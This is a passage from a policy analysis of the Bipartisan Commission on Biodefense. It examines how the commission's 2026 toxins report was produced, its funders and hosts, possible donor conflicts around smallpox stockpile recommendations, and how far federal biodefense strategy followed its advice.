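- How well do the treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover toxins?

It then reviewed earlier studies and federal strategies, budgets and research programs. On February 26, 2026, it held a public meeting, which Daschle and Ridge opened. The Atlantic Council's *Pick your poison* (2026), the meeting's program, lists nine outside speakers on three panels. On the first, speakers from INTERPOL, George Mason University and the National Defense University discussed how states, terrorists and criminals use toxins. Four scientists and physicians then covered detection, diagnosis and forensic work, and two specialists discussed food. Twelve days before the meeting, five European governments had announced that a toxin found in South American dart frogs had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which gave the commission a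 current example for the front of its report.

The staff combined what it had heard at the meeting with interviews and its reading. According to the commission's description of its method, the staff also considered the findings and recommendations in light of "the commissioners' own experiences." The commission does not explain how the staff did this, or whether commissioners rewrote anything. It thanked the ex officio members for "advice and input" but does not mention them in this description.

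Some of the resulting recommendations are very specific. The government's laboratory network has one branch for biological threats and another for chemical threats, and ricin can fall under either. A biological laboratory tests for the toxin itself, while a chemical laboratory measures a related substance, ricinine, in the patient. Hospitals have no guidelines on which branch to contact, which could delay confirmation of an attack. The commission therefore told the health secretary to have the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) write guidelines on diagnosing and treating the most dangerous toxins and send them to every emergency department in the country. The meeting's speakers included a CDC laboratory scientist and two medical toxicologists, who would have known this problem well.

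The treaty recommendation is similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxin as a weapon, but its declaration and inspection rules cover only two, ricin and saxitoxin. The commission urged the secretary of state to nominate seven more that the treaty organization's scientists had identified, plus the frog toxin. It admitted that no list would ever be complete, since the scientists had not chosen the frog toxin, and called for laboratory methods that could detect toxins whether or not they were listed. One of the speakers, Marc-Michael Blum, had run the treaty organization's laboratory. He may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission did not say which ideas came from which witness.

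The commission assigned each of the eight recommendations to officials and asked Congress to amend laws for four of them, fund six and oversee all eight. The first recommendation, on intelligence, would require a report to ten congressional committees, five in each chamber. The commission also linked every recommendation to a broader one in an earlier *Blueprint*. This saves the staff a lot of time, because the commissioners have already agreed on the general position and the new report only has to apply it.

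The report has gaps, however. Two of the eight research questions, on cleaning up contaminated areas and on military readiness, did not lead to a section or recommendation of their own. The sourcing is also uneven. To support the claim that AI and synthetic biology make new toxins possible, the staff cited a Washington Post article and an overview in an Indian dental journal, though they cited a much stronger source, a 2025 paper in *Science*, elsewhere in the report.

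### How the 2015 process compared

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense did far more work in public for its first report, hearing from 61 speakers at its four meetings. They included two sitting senators, the Republican Richard Burr and the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, as well as the president of the fire chiefs' association, a sheriff's sergeant from Maryland and a Postal Service manager responsible for delivering emergency medicines.

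Four outside groups also held workshops on hospitals, the needs of a large city, diseases shared by animals and people, and the development of drugs and vaccines. The panel then built a table that matched the witnesses' findings and proposals with the capabilities that Bush's biodefense directive required. The panel checked each entry through further research, interviews and its members' own experience.

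| | 2015 *Blueprint* | 2026 toxins report |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings | 4 | 1 |
| Speakers | 61 | 9 |
| Outside workshops | 4 | None listed |
| Time from last meeting to publication | Almost 7 months | About 3 months |
| Recommendations | 33 | 8 |

The panel's choice of the Vice President is an example of this process. Its final session was about leadership, and the speakers included Kadlec and another former White House biodefense adviser, Kenneth Bernard. Parker told the House Armed Services Committee that the panel had heard from three people who had held such posts, and then decided against bringing the job back. The panel therefore did not simply endorse the old jobs of its witnesses, one of whom had founded it.

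Still, some of the 61 speakers had ties to the panel. Alexander, Karesh, Parker and Poste were ex officio members. After the 2016 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman asked in writing how the panel had concluded that American troops were poorly protected against biological attack. Wainstein and Parker named Poste, "one of our ex officios," as one of their sources. Poste was well qualified to judge, but he had also helped review the staff's analysis, so his testimony was weaker confirmation than an outsider's would have been. Texas A&M, which employed Parker and was one of the panel's donors, hosted a workshop whose findings Parker presented to the panel. The MESH Coalition, which ran the workshop on hospitals, was also a donor.

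The smaller process of 2026 suits a narrower subject, and the commission can repeat it quickly. It published *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) less than five weeks after its June 2026 meeting on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in that meeting, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. The commission most needs its own advisers when the best-informed witnesses have products to sell, but it has no AI specialist among its ex officio members and so is less able to challenge what such companies tell it.

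### No numbers and no secrets

The commission acknowledged in both reports that it had not used quantitative methods. This is a serious weakness because two of the panel's five research questions in 2015 were about value for money and probably cannot be answered without numbers. One asked whether the country's investments were "commensurate with the challenge," and the other asked which efforts had brought "a significant return on investment."

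The toxins report has the same problem. The commission asked Congress to fund six recommendations but did not estimate their costs or rank them by how much harm each might prevent. It also advised the government to favor treatments that work against many toxins over vaccines against a single one. That may be right, but it depends on how well the broader treatments would work and what they would cost. A congressional office that wanted to fund the recommendations would first have to estimate their costs and benefits itself.

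Statistics would not have improved every recommendation. Toxin attacks are rare, so estimates of their likelihood would be mostly guesswork, and hospitals should know which laboratory to call whatever the estimates are. The commission does its best work on organizational failures like this one, which people who have worked in the system can describe.

The lack of classified material mainly affects the claims about foreign weapons, for which the commission relied on public statements by the State Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Where those statements were insufficient, it reasoned that toxins had been part of past weapons programs and that "we should assume they remain part" of present ones. That assumption is sensible for planning, but it is not evidence. The commission recommended a new intelligence estimate on toxins and an investigation into what happened to old Soviet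 and Iraqi stocks. Agencies may already have done some of this work in secret, and the commission would have no way of knowing.

The 2015 panel gave a confusing account of whether it had used classified intelligence. It described the study as "a wholly unclassified endeavor" when explaining its method. But in an endnote it wrote that both classified and unclassified intelligence had informed its discussion of the threat, and that it had left out some unclassified facts because including them would have produced classified statements. Wainstein told the House subcommittee that the panel had received no classified briefing. Perhaps the endnote refers to what members and advisers remembered from their years in government, but the panel should have said so, because readers need to know whether a report relies on secret sources they cannot check.

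### What the commissioners' names add

*Promote the Antidote* lists the ten commissioners at the front, but it has no signatures, preface or letter from the chairs. The commission publishes the recommendations as its own, so the commissioners will have to defend them.

Staff-written work is normal in Washington. Members of Congress rarely draft their own bills, but the bills are still considered theirs. The commissioners probably contribute mainly by judging what officials will accept and which committee could act on it. Staff members may hold back a weak proposal if they know that Ridge or Shalala will have to explain it to former colleagues. This kind of influence would be hard to see in the finished report.

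The commissioners' names on a report do not guarantee that they checked the details, and the toxins report contains errors they should have caught. One involves assigning a task to the right official, which is supposed to be one of the commission's strengths. In the text of the first recommendation, the commission told the director of the CIA to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, but in the summary table it gave that task to the director of national intelligence, whose office normally produces such estimates.

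The recommendation on criminal penalties contains a worse mistake. The commission wanted Congress to tell the United States Sentencing Commission to remove the ten-year statutory maximum for possessing toxins without a justified purpose. But the Sentencing Commission only writes guidelines for judges, and Congress sets statutory maximums. The commission also cited the law it wanted to amend as Public Law 101-289 instead of 101-298. Brooks and Wainstein are former United States attorneys, and either could probably have spotted the sentencing error in a few minutes. They may have read for the general argument and trusted the staff with the rest.

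These errors are easy to fix, and a congressional lawyer would correct them before they got into a bill. But they suggest that the commission needs a more formal review, in which a named commissioner or outside expert with the right background approves each recommendation. The commission has three ex officio members, down from eight in 2024, so it has fewer people to do this.

Another option is to give experts full seats. Congress did this with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which it created in the defense authorization law for 2022. The commission's *About the Commissioners* lists four sitting members of Congress, two from each party, and seven members from industry, universities and government. As commissioners, the scientists and executives share responsibility for the recommendations.

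The biodefense commission would benefit from more specialists who, like Hamburg and Panjabi, are publicly responsible for its advice. But giving Libby and Karesh full seats would make their histories a bigger problem, because the other commissioners would have to answer for them as colleagues. As ex officio members, Libby and Karesh can share what they know with the commission without publicly representing it.

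## Host institutions and funders

The commission has no legal identity, so it cannot give donors tax receipts or put anyone on a payroll. Other organizations have always done this for it, and different ones have filled this role since 2014, with several changes. It has had the same main funder since 2015.

### What a host and a fiscal sponsor provide

A host gives the commission rooms, administration, publicity and a name that people in Washington recognize. A fiscal sponsor accepts the donations, pays the bills and often employs the staff, usually in exchange for a percentage of the money raised. One organization can do both jobs.

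According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Support Us*, donors who give by mail should make their checks out to New Venture Fund, a Washington charity, and put the commission's name in the memo line. New Venture Fund provides the tax receipt. Legally, the donation goes to New Venture Fund, which must control how the money is spent and account for it to the tax authorities. A sponsor like this could therefore refuse to pay for anything that might endanger its charitable status, such as campaigning for a candidate.

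A host has less formal power, but it can attach conditions to the use of its name and can ask the commission to leave. The commission does not appear to have published its agreement with any host or sponsor, so outsiders cannot tell who owns the commission's name or who would keep an unspent grant if a dispute ended the arrangement.

### From Hudson to the Atlantic Council

The dates below come from acknowledgments and announcements, so some are approximate.

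| Date | Host | Who handled the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Hudson Institute; Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies | Unclear |
| 2016 | The same two, plus the Potomac Institute | Potomac Institute, for at least one large grant |
| By March 2020 until at least spring 2024 | Probably Hudson Institute | Hudson Institute |
| After spring 2024 | Unclear | New Venture Fund |
| From September 2025 | Atlantic Council | Unclear |

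Hudson is a conservative think tank best known for its work on defense and foreign policy. When the first report came out, Hudson's president, Kenneth Weinstein (not the commissioner Kenneth Wainstein), said in Hudson Institute's *Groundbreaking study examines national biodefense vulnerabilities* that the idea of a national commission on bioterrorism had come from Hudson. The panel's members credited Kadlec with the idea.

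Hudson's name would have reassured many Republicans, who were about to control both houses of Congress when the panel first met. Democrats had some reason to be wary, especially because Libby, an ex officio member, was a Hudson executive. The presence of Lieberman, Shalala and Daschle on the panel probably eased most of that concern.

The Inter-University Center was a small academic program administered by the Potomac Institute, a think tank that specializes in science, technology and national security. Neither is well known in party politics. The Potomac Institute (2016) listed itself as a third institutional sponsor in September 2016, a month after the panel received a $1.3 million grant through it. By March 2020 the commission was naming Hudson as its fiscal sponsor, and it thanked Hudson in that role in the 2024 *Blueprint*. The commission does not seem to have explained the change.

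New Venture Fund's reputation is nearly the opposite of Hudson's. It and several other funds used administrative services from Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consulting firm. Georgetown University's Business for Impact describes these funds as intermediaries through which donors pool money for work on subjects such as education. Republicans often attacked Arabella over its ties to the Democratic Party, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. O'Neil (2025) included New Venture Fund among the names familiar to anyone who had followed Arabella, in an article for the conservative Daily Signal titled *What, Exactly, Just Happened to the Left's Dark Money Behemoth Arabella Advisors?* The "dark money" in the title means political spending by groups that do not reveal their donors.

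A Republican aide who looked up how to donate to the commission could find that article in a few minutes. There is no sign that New Venture Fund influenced the commission's recommendations, and the commission was a small client, since the fund and two sister funds helped finance nearly 200 projects in a single year. But the commission has two chairs so that busy officials don't have to check for partisan motives, and a sponsor with this reputation gives them a reason to check.

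New Venture Fund answered its critics in *Staying True to Work that Strengthens Democracy* (2025). The paper quotes the head of DonorsTrust, a fund popular with conservative donors, who had warned against "dangerous" rhetoric that turns philanthropy into a weapon. It also presents New Venture Fund's annual tax filing as part of "appropriate oversight and transparency." However, the public version of such a filing leaves out donors' names, so it would not show who pays for the commission.

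The Atlantic Council is a centrist, internationalist think tank that strongly supports NATO. Its Scowcroft Center, which houses the commission, is named after Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush. For most Democrats and for Republicans like Scowcroft, the Atlantic Council is a safer name than Hudson or New Venture Fund. Republicans who distrust NATO and foreign policy institutions may be less impressed. Many of them would also discount the signatures of Ridge and Upton, so the new host does little to fix the commission's weakness with Trump's supporters.

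The move to the Atlantic Council is the only one for which the commission has given reasons. When the Atlantic Council (2025) announced it on September 25, Shalala said that the council's "global platform and network" made it the ideal home and that the commission would expand its work internationally. George mentioned working with leaders around the world. These reasons are plausible, but the commission still addresses nearly all of its recommendations to American officials.

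The timing suggests another possible reason. In late June 2025 the Gates Foundation decided to stop making grants to funds that Arabella administered, according to a New York Times report quoted in Capital Research Center's *Bill Gates to Stop Grantmaking via Arabella Advisors*. Several groups took steps to leave New Venture Fund that summer, as IBTimes UK's *Gates Foundation Axes Grants to Arabella Advisors* (2025) reported, and some Arabella clients feared that Trump might freeze their assets or order investigations. The commission may have had similar worries, but it has not said so. It may not have left New Venture Fund at all, since a project can change its host and keep its fiscal sponsor.

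Arabella closed that November. New Venture Fund led the purchase of Arabella's fiscal sponsorship business, and about 243 employees moved to a new company called Sunflower Services. If the commission was still a client, the business providing its administrative services changed owners within two months of the commission's move.

### The Open Philanthropy grants

By early February 2015, the panel had held two meetings and raised about $125,000 toward an expected budget of about $570,000, and all of its early funding had come from the biodefense industry, according to Open Philanthropy. The panel delayed its third meeting because it was short of money, and the staff warned that they might have to pause.

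Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes money mainly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In mid-February 2015 the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, said it would cover what the panel needed, and the third meeting took place on March 12. Open Philanthropy guessed that without more money the panel would have canceled its last two meetings and tried to publish a shorter report.

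Open Philanthropy has supported the commission ever since. Details of the awards below come from the funder's grant pages, mainly the one on the 2018 renewal and *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*, which covers the 2020 grants and lists the later ones.

| Award | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $300,000 | First report and outreach |
| August 2016 | $1,300,000 | Through the end of 2017 |
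| February 2017 | $500,000 | Addition to the 2016 grant |
| January 2018 | $2,588,162 | Two years |
| February 2020 | $2,970,000 | Two grants |
| December 2021 | $1,350,000 | Length not given |
| July 2022 | $5,200,000 | Two years |
| 2025 | $4,600,000 | Two grants over two years |
| **Total** | **$18,808,162** | |

The commission's announcements mostly agree with these figures. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022) reported the same $5.2 million. The commission's *Commission Receives $2.62 Million Grant to Defend America Against Biological Threats* (2020) reported $350,000 less than the funder now lists, probably because Open Philanthropy updated the amount that October. The commission seems never to have added the difference to its running total, which it gave as $8.66 million in *Commission Receives $1.35 Million Grant to Help Take Preemptive Action* (2022). The funder's figures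 come to just over $9 million.

The grants have also become larger. The 2018 award was about $1.3 million a year, the 2022 award $2.6 million and the 2025 award $2.3 million. The staff did not grow in proportion, although it had a fifth member in February 2024. The extra money may have gone to events, publicity, higher salaries or a larger group of commissioners, but the commission does not appear to have published a budget that shows how it was spent.

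### Salaries and honoraria

Open Philanthropy did publish figures for the first two grants. The largest item in the panel's 2015 budget was $196,000 for honoraria, which paid members roughly $8,000 to $10,000 each per event. Salaries for staff and administrators came to $102,500, and public relations to $104,000. The panel therefore spent almost twice as much on its well-known members' time as on the people who drafted the report.

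At those rates, fees for six members at the first two meetings would have totaled $96,000 to $120,000. That is most of the $125,000 the panel had raised by then, all of it from companies with a stake in biodefense. The panel may have paid the fees later, when it had other money, but it incurred them while those companies were its only donors.

By the next grant, the balance had shifted toward staff. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2016 award, *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense*, gives the shares of a "notional budget" through 2017. The dollar amounts below apply those shares to the $1.3 million grant and are only illustrative, because the panel had other donors and received another $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

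| Item | Share | Illustration on $1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff salaries | 49% | $637,000 |
| Honoraria for panel members | 17% | $221,000 |
| Public relations and communications | 16% | $208,000 |
| Policy support | 9% | $117,000 |
| Travel | 4% | $52,000 |
| Administration | 3% | $39,000 |
| Catering | 2% | $26,000 |

If split evenly, the honoraria would have given each of the six members about $37,000 over roughly 17 months. That is not a large sum for people like Ridge and Daschle, and paying them is defensible, since they had to prepare for meetings, question witnesses and promote the results. A fee per event does not depend on what a member recommends, but it does give members a small personal interest in keeping the commission going.

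Readers should at least know about the payments. The commission does not appear to disclose whether it still pays honoraria, or how much. A senator who hears Ridge recommend a new White House post might reasonably assume he is unpaid.

The panel also planned to hire a government relations firm to build relationships in Congress and with the next administration. Its six members already included two former senators and two former congressmen, but it evidently still needed help with the routine work of getting meetings and following up on them.

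### A funder with different priorities

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2015 that it and the panel might disagree. It wrote that the panel was concerned with defending the United States, while Open Philanthropy would rather set priorities "from a global humanitarian perspective." It also cared more about germs that could cause a pandemic than about weapons such as anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. It considered it possible but unlikely that it would actively oppose some of the panel's recommendations.

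Open Philanthropy had a similar concern in 2016. The panel planned to push for three to five of its 33 recommendations, but would not choose them until after the award. Open Philanthropy called this its "primary concern" and gave the money anyway, partly because it liked most of the 33 and partly because it believed the panel had already influenced legislation. The grant was for general support, so the panel could spend it on its own priorities.

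Open Philanthropy did not wait for the list, which suggests it was not trying to direct the panel's work. But even without instructions, the panel's staff knew which subjects it ranked higher, because they reviewed both grant pages before publication. They also knew they would eventually need another grant.

Some of the commission's later work closely fits its main funder's interests, including its Apollo Program for ending pandemics and its recent work on AI and biology. But the commission has also written about protecting farms, and in its 2026 report on toxins it criticized policymakers for a focus on contagious threats much like the one Open Philanthropy had described as its own preference in 2015. That report is the best public evidence that the commission still chooses subjects its main funder ranks lower.

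This does not rule out influence on smaller decisions, such as which recommendations the staff spend the most time promoting. Outsiders would need the commission's grant proposals and its reports to the funder to check this.

### Bavarian Nordic and the smallpox report

The *Sponsors / Donors* page on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's website lists only two current donors, Open Philanthropy and Bavarian Nordic. Bavarian Nordic is a Danish company that makes a smallpox vaccine the United States buys for its emergency stockpile, while Open Philanthropy has no products to sell to the government.

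In February 2024 the commission published a report on smallpox and related viruses, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Box the Pox* (2024). Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but the commission worried that an enemy might still hold weapons made from it or that someone might rebuild the virus in a laboratory. Two of the nine recommendations bear directly on what the government buys:

- The health secretary should consider related viruses, such as mpox, when reviewing each year how much smallpox vaccine and medicine the stockpile needs.
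- Congress should require the secretary to replace used supplies with a mixture of smallpox vaccines and antivirals that the Food and Drug Administration has already approved, and should provide enough money to buy them.

The first would tend to raise estimates of what the country needs, and the second would turn that need into orders. Bavarian Nordic was in a position to gain from both.

Other donors were in the same position. At the time, the FDA had approved two smallpox vaccines, one made by Bavarian Nordic and the other by Emergent BioSolutions, and two antivirals, one owned by Emergent and the other made by SIGA Technologies. Emergent and SIGA are both on the commission's list of past donors. Every approved product the government could have bought under the second recommendation therefore came from a company that had given the commission money.

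The commission did not disclose in its report that vaccine makers had helped pay for its work. It thanked its donors without naming them and described its supporters as "academia, foundations, and industry." A week after the report's publication, Daschle and Upton promoted the recommendations in The Hill's *Smallpox is still a threat to America, 40 years after its eradication*. They called the commission "independent" and wrote that experts feared the stockpile had "not nearly enough vaccine," but did not mention the vaccine makers' funding.

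The commission was also careless about whether the stockpile was sufficient, the question that mattered most to these companies. On one page it stated, without a source, that the stockpile did not yet meet the government's own requirements. On the next it wrote that "debate continues" over the question. It did not estimate how many more doses the country needed or what they would cost.

Much can be said in the commission's defense. Most of the nine recommendations are about other things, including intelligence on foreign laboratories, rapid tests and research on how smallpox would spread today. The commission did not recommend any company's product by name, and it asked for a mixture, which gave Bavarian Nordic less than the company might have wanted. The commission thought restocking only with "safer vaccine" had made sense during the 2022 mpox outbreak, but it now wanted the government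 to diversify, which could mean buying from Bavarian Nordic's competitors.

A month later, the National Academies' *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics* (2024) also called for better preparation. The full study, *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), noted that Bavarian Nordic's vaccine and SIGA's antiviral, both developed for smallpox, had proved useful against mpox. The Academies' shared concern makes it much less likely that the commission invented a problem to please its donors. It gives weaker support to the commission's specific advice on purchases, because the Academies put more emphasis on research, including work with live smallpox virus.

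It is also unclear whether Bavarian Nordic was giving money while the staff wrote the smallpox report. The company is on both the current and past donor lists. The commission gives no dates or amounts, so a $5,000 gift in 2016 would look the same as a $200,000 gift in 2024, although the two would raise very different concerns. A copy of the donor page that lists the company as a current donor still names Hudson as fiscal sponsor. The smallpox report does too, so the page and the report may come from the same period.

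The problem goes beyond one company. When Greenwood joined the panel, he was president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's main trade association, which has also donated to the panel. He knew the industry well and his job was public, but he was helping to write recommendations on drug and vaccine development while working for the companies that could benefit from them.

### Safeguards

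The commission's main safeguard is its public list of donors, which allows outsiders to question its funding. But the commission does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy, a limit on corporate gifts or a reply to concerns about its donors.

Hudson had stronger rules, at least on paper. Hudson Institute's *Institutional Integrity and Transparency* states that Hudson accepts money with no understanding that the outcome of its work is "in any way predetermined," and that it publishes the sources and levels of nearly all its revenue each year. Those rules cover Hudson as a whole, so a reader who found a vaccine maker in its annual report might still not know whether the money was for the commission. Rules like these also stop applying when a commission changes sponsors, so the commission needs its own.

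The simplest improvement would be to list in each report every donor with a financial interest in its subject, with the amount and date of each gift. The commission could also refuse money from companies whose products it is about to discuss. It could probably afford to lose that income, since it receives more than $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

### Relying on one main donor

Large grants from a foundation have made the commission less dependent on industry. In early 2015 its only funders were companies that sold biodefense products. Their gifts are now probably a small part of its income, though the commission has not published the share. The grants also let the staff plan two years ahead, which would have been difficult with occasional corporate donations.

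The drawback is that the commission now depends on one organization's decisions. Ridge called Open Philanthropy's support "absolutely critical" in 2022, as Lieberman had two years earlier. Sixteen former donors, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the conservative-leaning Smith Richardson Foundation, are no longer on the current list. Relying on Moskovitz's money also carries some political risk, because he is a major Democratic donor.

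The arrangement has been stable so far. Open Philanthropy has renewed its support through three presidencies, a pandemic, the death of a co-chair and at least two changes of host or sponsor. If the latest two-year award began in 2025, it will run out in 2027. If Open Philanthropy then lost interest in biodefense policy or decided another group could do the work better, the commission would need to replace about $2.3 million a year. The Atlantic Council could continue to lend its name and rooms, and some commissioners might work without fees, but the four staff members would still need salaries. The commission names only one other current donor, Bavarian Nordic.

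## What the government adopted and how much the commission caused

Open Philanthropy has given the commission nearly $19 million to improve federal biodefense policy, so it is fair to ask what has changed. The commission and its supporters make four different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- Officials cite the commission's work.
- Laws and strategies match its recommendations.
- The commission caused those laws and strategies.
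- The country is safer because of them.

Citations of the commission's reports are easy to find, but an official can praise a report without acting on it. A law may match a recommendation that many other people were also making, and a policy that the commission did bring about may have little effect. The best test case for the commission's influence is the national biodefense strategy, which the panel proposed in 2015 and two presidents have since issued.

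### How the strategy became law

The panel's third recommendation called for a single strategy to bring together separate presidential directives, and it had six action items. The White House was supposed to spend the first year gathering existing policies and working out what they required. It would then study past spending and write the strategy and a plan for carrying it out.

The House acted first. When Wainstein and Parker testified in February 2016, the subcommittee's chairman, Joe Wilson of South Carolina, introduced the hearing as an overview of the panel's findings and recommendations, according to the House Armed Services Committee's record. Eleven weeks later, the U.S. House of Representatives (2016) posted subcommittee proposals for the defense authorization bill, including a section called "National Biodefense Strategy." Congress passes this bill every year, so it can include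 measures that might never get a vote by themselves.

In a formal statement on the House bill that May, President Obama's White House objected that a comprehensive strategy was unnecessary because several presidential directives already governed biodefense. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense reported this response in *Biodefense Indicators* (2016), a review of the panel's first year. White House staff had begun their own review of biodefense policy, but the panel could not tell what they would do with it.

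Ron Johnson, who had chaired the first hearing on the panel's report, introduced a more ambitious bill in the Senate with Joni Ernst on May 23, and his committee approved it two days later. Lieberman said in the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *Biodefense panel lauds bill advanced by Johnson, Senate Homeland* (2016) that the bill would harmonize the "trove of directives and policies" behind a $6 billion system. But ProPublica's record of the bill ends with its placement on the Senate calendar on August 30.

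Johnson's bill would have made the President responsible for the strategy, created the White House coordination council that the panel wanted, and required agencies to report their biodefense spending. The House bill gave the job of writing the strategy to the secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture.

The final defense act followed the House approach. Obama signed it in December 2016, although his White House had called the strategy unnecessary seven months earlier. He was very unlikely to veto an act of nearly 1,000 pages over one section on biodefense.

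The panel therefore got the strategy it wanted but not the leadership. It had argued in 2015 that no department can give orders to the others, yet Congress had now assigned the work to four departments.

### What two presidents did with it

Trump issued the first National Biodefense Strategy on September 18, 2018. An accompanying presidential memorandum put the health secretary in charge of a steering committee drawn from across the government.

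In its 2021 progress report, *Biodefense in Crisis*, the commission called the strategy a critical step but criticized what followed. The implementation plan had no tasks or timelines for each objective and no division of responsibility among agencies. Officials were also supposed to list every federal biodefense program and its cost, but they delivered the first such assessment in late 2020, too late to help with decisions on COVID-19.

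The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found a similar weakness. GAO (2020) recommended that the health department plan how to staff and support the team coordinating the strategy. The department agreed, but its efforts did not meet the intent of the recommendation. Biden's updated strategy, issued in October 2022, moved leadership to the White House. By February 2024, the department had told GAO that it no longer had the authority to act on the recommendation.

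Biden's change matched what the commission had been recommending since 2015, but the old arrangement had just performed badly in a pandemic, so his officials had reason to change it even without the commission's advice.

The strategy's scope is also weak evidence of the commission's influence. The strategy covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, as the commission had recommended, but Obama's 2009 and 2012 strategies had already moved in that direction.

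### The Vice President never got the job

The panel thought the single best thing the administration could do was to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense. When Vice President Biden met the panel in December 2015, he agreed that the White House could manage biodefense better. The Obama administration considered the proposal but instead created a senior director for global health security and biodefense on the National Security Council staff. The panel welcomed the new post but still rated the response to its recommendation "inaction," because the director could not act for the President in dealing with Congress and the agencies.

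Trump's first administration eliminated that directorate. On February 26, 2020, with COVID-19 spreading, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response. Pence's authority covered only the pandemic. Biden later placed biodefense with the National Security Council rather than with Vice President Kamala Harris.

Pence's assignment is the closest the recommendation has come to a trial, and the commission itself described the federal response as "often disorganized and contradictory." The commission could reasonably argue that Pence took over in an emergency, without the permanent role or budget powers it had recommended. Still, his experience suggests that a Vice President's rank is not enough to make agencies work together.

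The strategy was much easier to adopt than putting the Vice President in charge. A president can issue a strategy without giving up any power, and Congress can order cabinet secretaries to write one. Putting the Vice President in charge would have required the President to hand over a major policy area, including some control of agencies' budgets, and the President's own staff had reasons to resist.

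By 2021 the commission acknowledged that its plan "did not appeal to either the Obama or Trump Administrations." It proposed a deputy national security advisor for biodefense, overseen by the Vice President, and warned in the same report that the National Security Advisor had "too much on their plate" to give biodefense sustained attention. Three years later it recommended that the National Security Advisor take the lead, with a deputy handling the daily work. Adding a deputy partly answers the objection, but the commission also seems to have settled for something a president might accept.

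### The commission's scorecards

The commission has twice published an overall count of what the government did with its 2015 action items. In 2016 it rated only the 46 items it had expected to take a year or less. In 2021 it rated all 87, using information up to that January.

| Rating | December 2016 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2 (4%) | 3 (3%) |
| Some action | 17 (37%) | 56 (64%) |
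| No action | 27 (59%) | 22 (25%) |
| Emergency action only | Not used | 6 (7%) |
| **Total** | **46** | **87** |

Lieberman gave slightly different figures when the 2021 report came out, with 54 items in the "some action" group and 24 in the "no action" group. The table uses the report's numbers.

The commission had said in 2015 that the government could carry out the whole list within five years. By that standard, the government failed on 84 of the 87 items. But the commission could also have combined the completed and partial items and reported progress on 68 percent of the list. Both figures describe the same record, so a reader needs to know what counted as partially complete.

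The commission gave the government credit for very little. In 2016 the panel credited the White House with partial action on gathering biodefense policies for a strategy, even though the White House had said no strategy was needed. The panel also gave partial credit for its proposal to limit administrative costs in a hospital preparedness program, although a House committee had removed the provision from a bill. In 2021 the commission rated the Vice President's budget authority "crisis action," but its explanation does not mention Pence receiving any such authority, so "no action" would have been more accurate.

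The panel could also be strict. If Congress acted on a task the panel had assigned to the White House, the panel acknowledged the work but did not change the rating. Its ratings therefore measured both whether the government had acted and whether the right official had done so.

The two items with the top rating, both listed as completed in 2016, were funding increases, one for a network of animal health laboratories and one for public health emergency grants to states and cities. Congress included both in a spending law that Obama signed about seven weeks after the panel's report. Budget negotiations take months, so the panel probably had little to do with either increase.

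The commission launched an online tracker in April 2021, announced in its *New Interactive Tracker to Provide Real-Time Updates on Federal Biodefense Actions* (2021). It does not appear to have published another overall total since then. Its 2024 *Blueprint* replaced the original items, which makes the old list harder to follow over time. A final score for the 2015 list, published before the new list began, would have shown how much the government did from 2021 to 2024, after COVID-19 had proved the danger.

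### Citations and matching bills

In June 2016 John Brennan, then the CIA director, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the commission had set out the threat and possible responses "very clearly." He also called for a national strategy. Brennan had no obvious reason to flatter the commission, so his remarks are good evidence that its report had reached senior officials.

Media impressions are a less useful measure. In its impact summary, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense credited the press conference for its first report with 129,462,196 "media impressions." An impression is usually a chance for someone to see a story, so the figure does not measure how many people read about the report or changed their minds.

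The panel also prepared a list of its successes for publicity, in which it credited its report with inspiring an industry roundtable and two hearings by a House homeland security subcommittee in February 2016 (Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, 2019). That is plausible, since the subcommittee's parent committee had heard from the panel three months earlier. But biodefense was already getting a lot of attention. By the panel's own count, 15 congressional committees held 34 oversight hearings related to it in the year after the report.

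The same list matches bills to numbered recommendations. For example, it links two action items on drug and vaccine contracts to the Medical Countermeasure Innovation Act, which a Senate committee approved in March 2016. But senators had introduced that bill in September 2015, a month before the panel published its report. The panel may have helped the bill advance, but it could not have inspired the bill and may even have taken some ideas from the people who wrote it.

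### Who caused the strategy law?

The fullest public argument for crediting the panel is in Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense — General Support (2016)*, which explains the $1.3 million grant. Open Philanthropy noted that the House defense bill and the Senate bill both contained language reflecting two of the panel's three main recommendations, the strategy and the White House council. It accepted that Congress might have produced similar legislation anyway, but thought it reasonable to credit the panel because the bills reflected the panel's "specific recommendations."

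Open Philanthropy's evidence was fairly thin. Its program officer read the 2015 report, spoke to the panel's staff by phone three times, and judged the panel's influence on policy from materials the staff supplied. Open Philanthropy does not mention interviewing the congressional aides who wrote the bills. It also seems to have overstated the match, since the panel's review that December credited only the Senate bill with creating the council.

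There were several other possible causes:

- **Earlier advice.** GAO had already found that more than two dozen presidential appointees had biodefense duties and nobody oversaw them all. The WMD Commission had also pressed Congress on biological threats.
- **Outbreaks.** Ebola had exposed poor coordination in 2014, and Congress was arguing about money for Zika while it considered the two bills.
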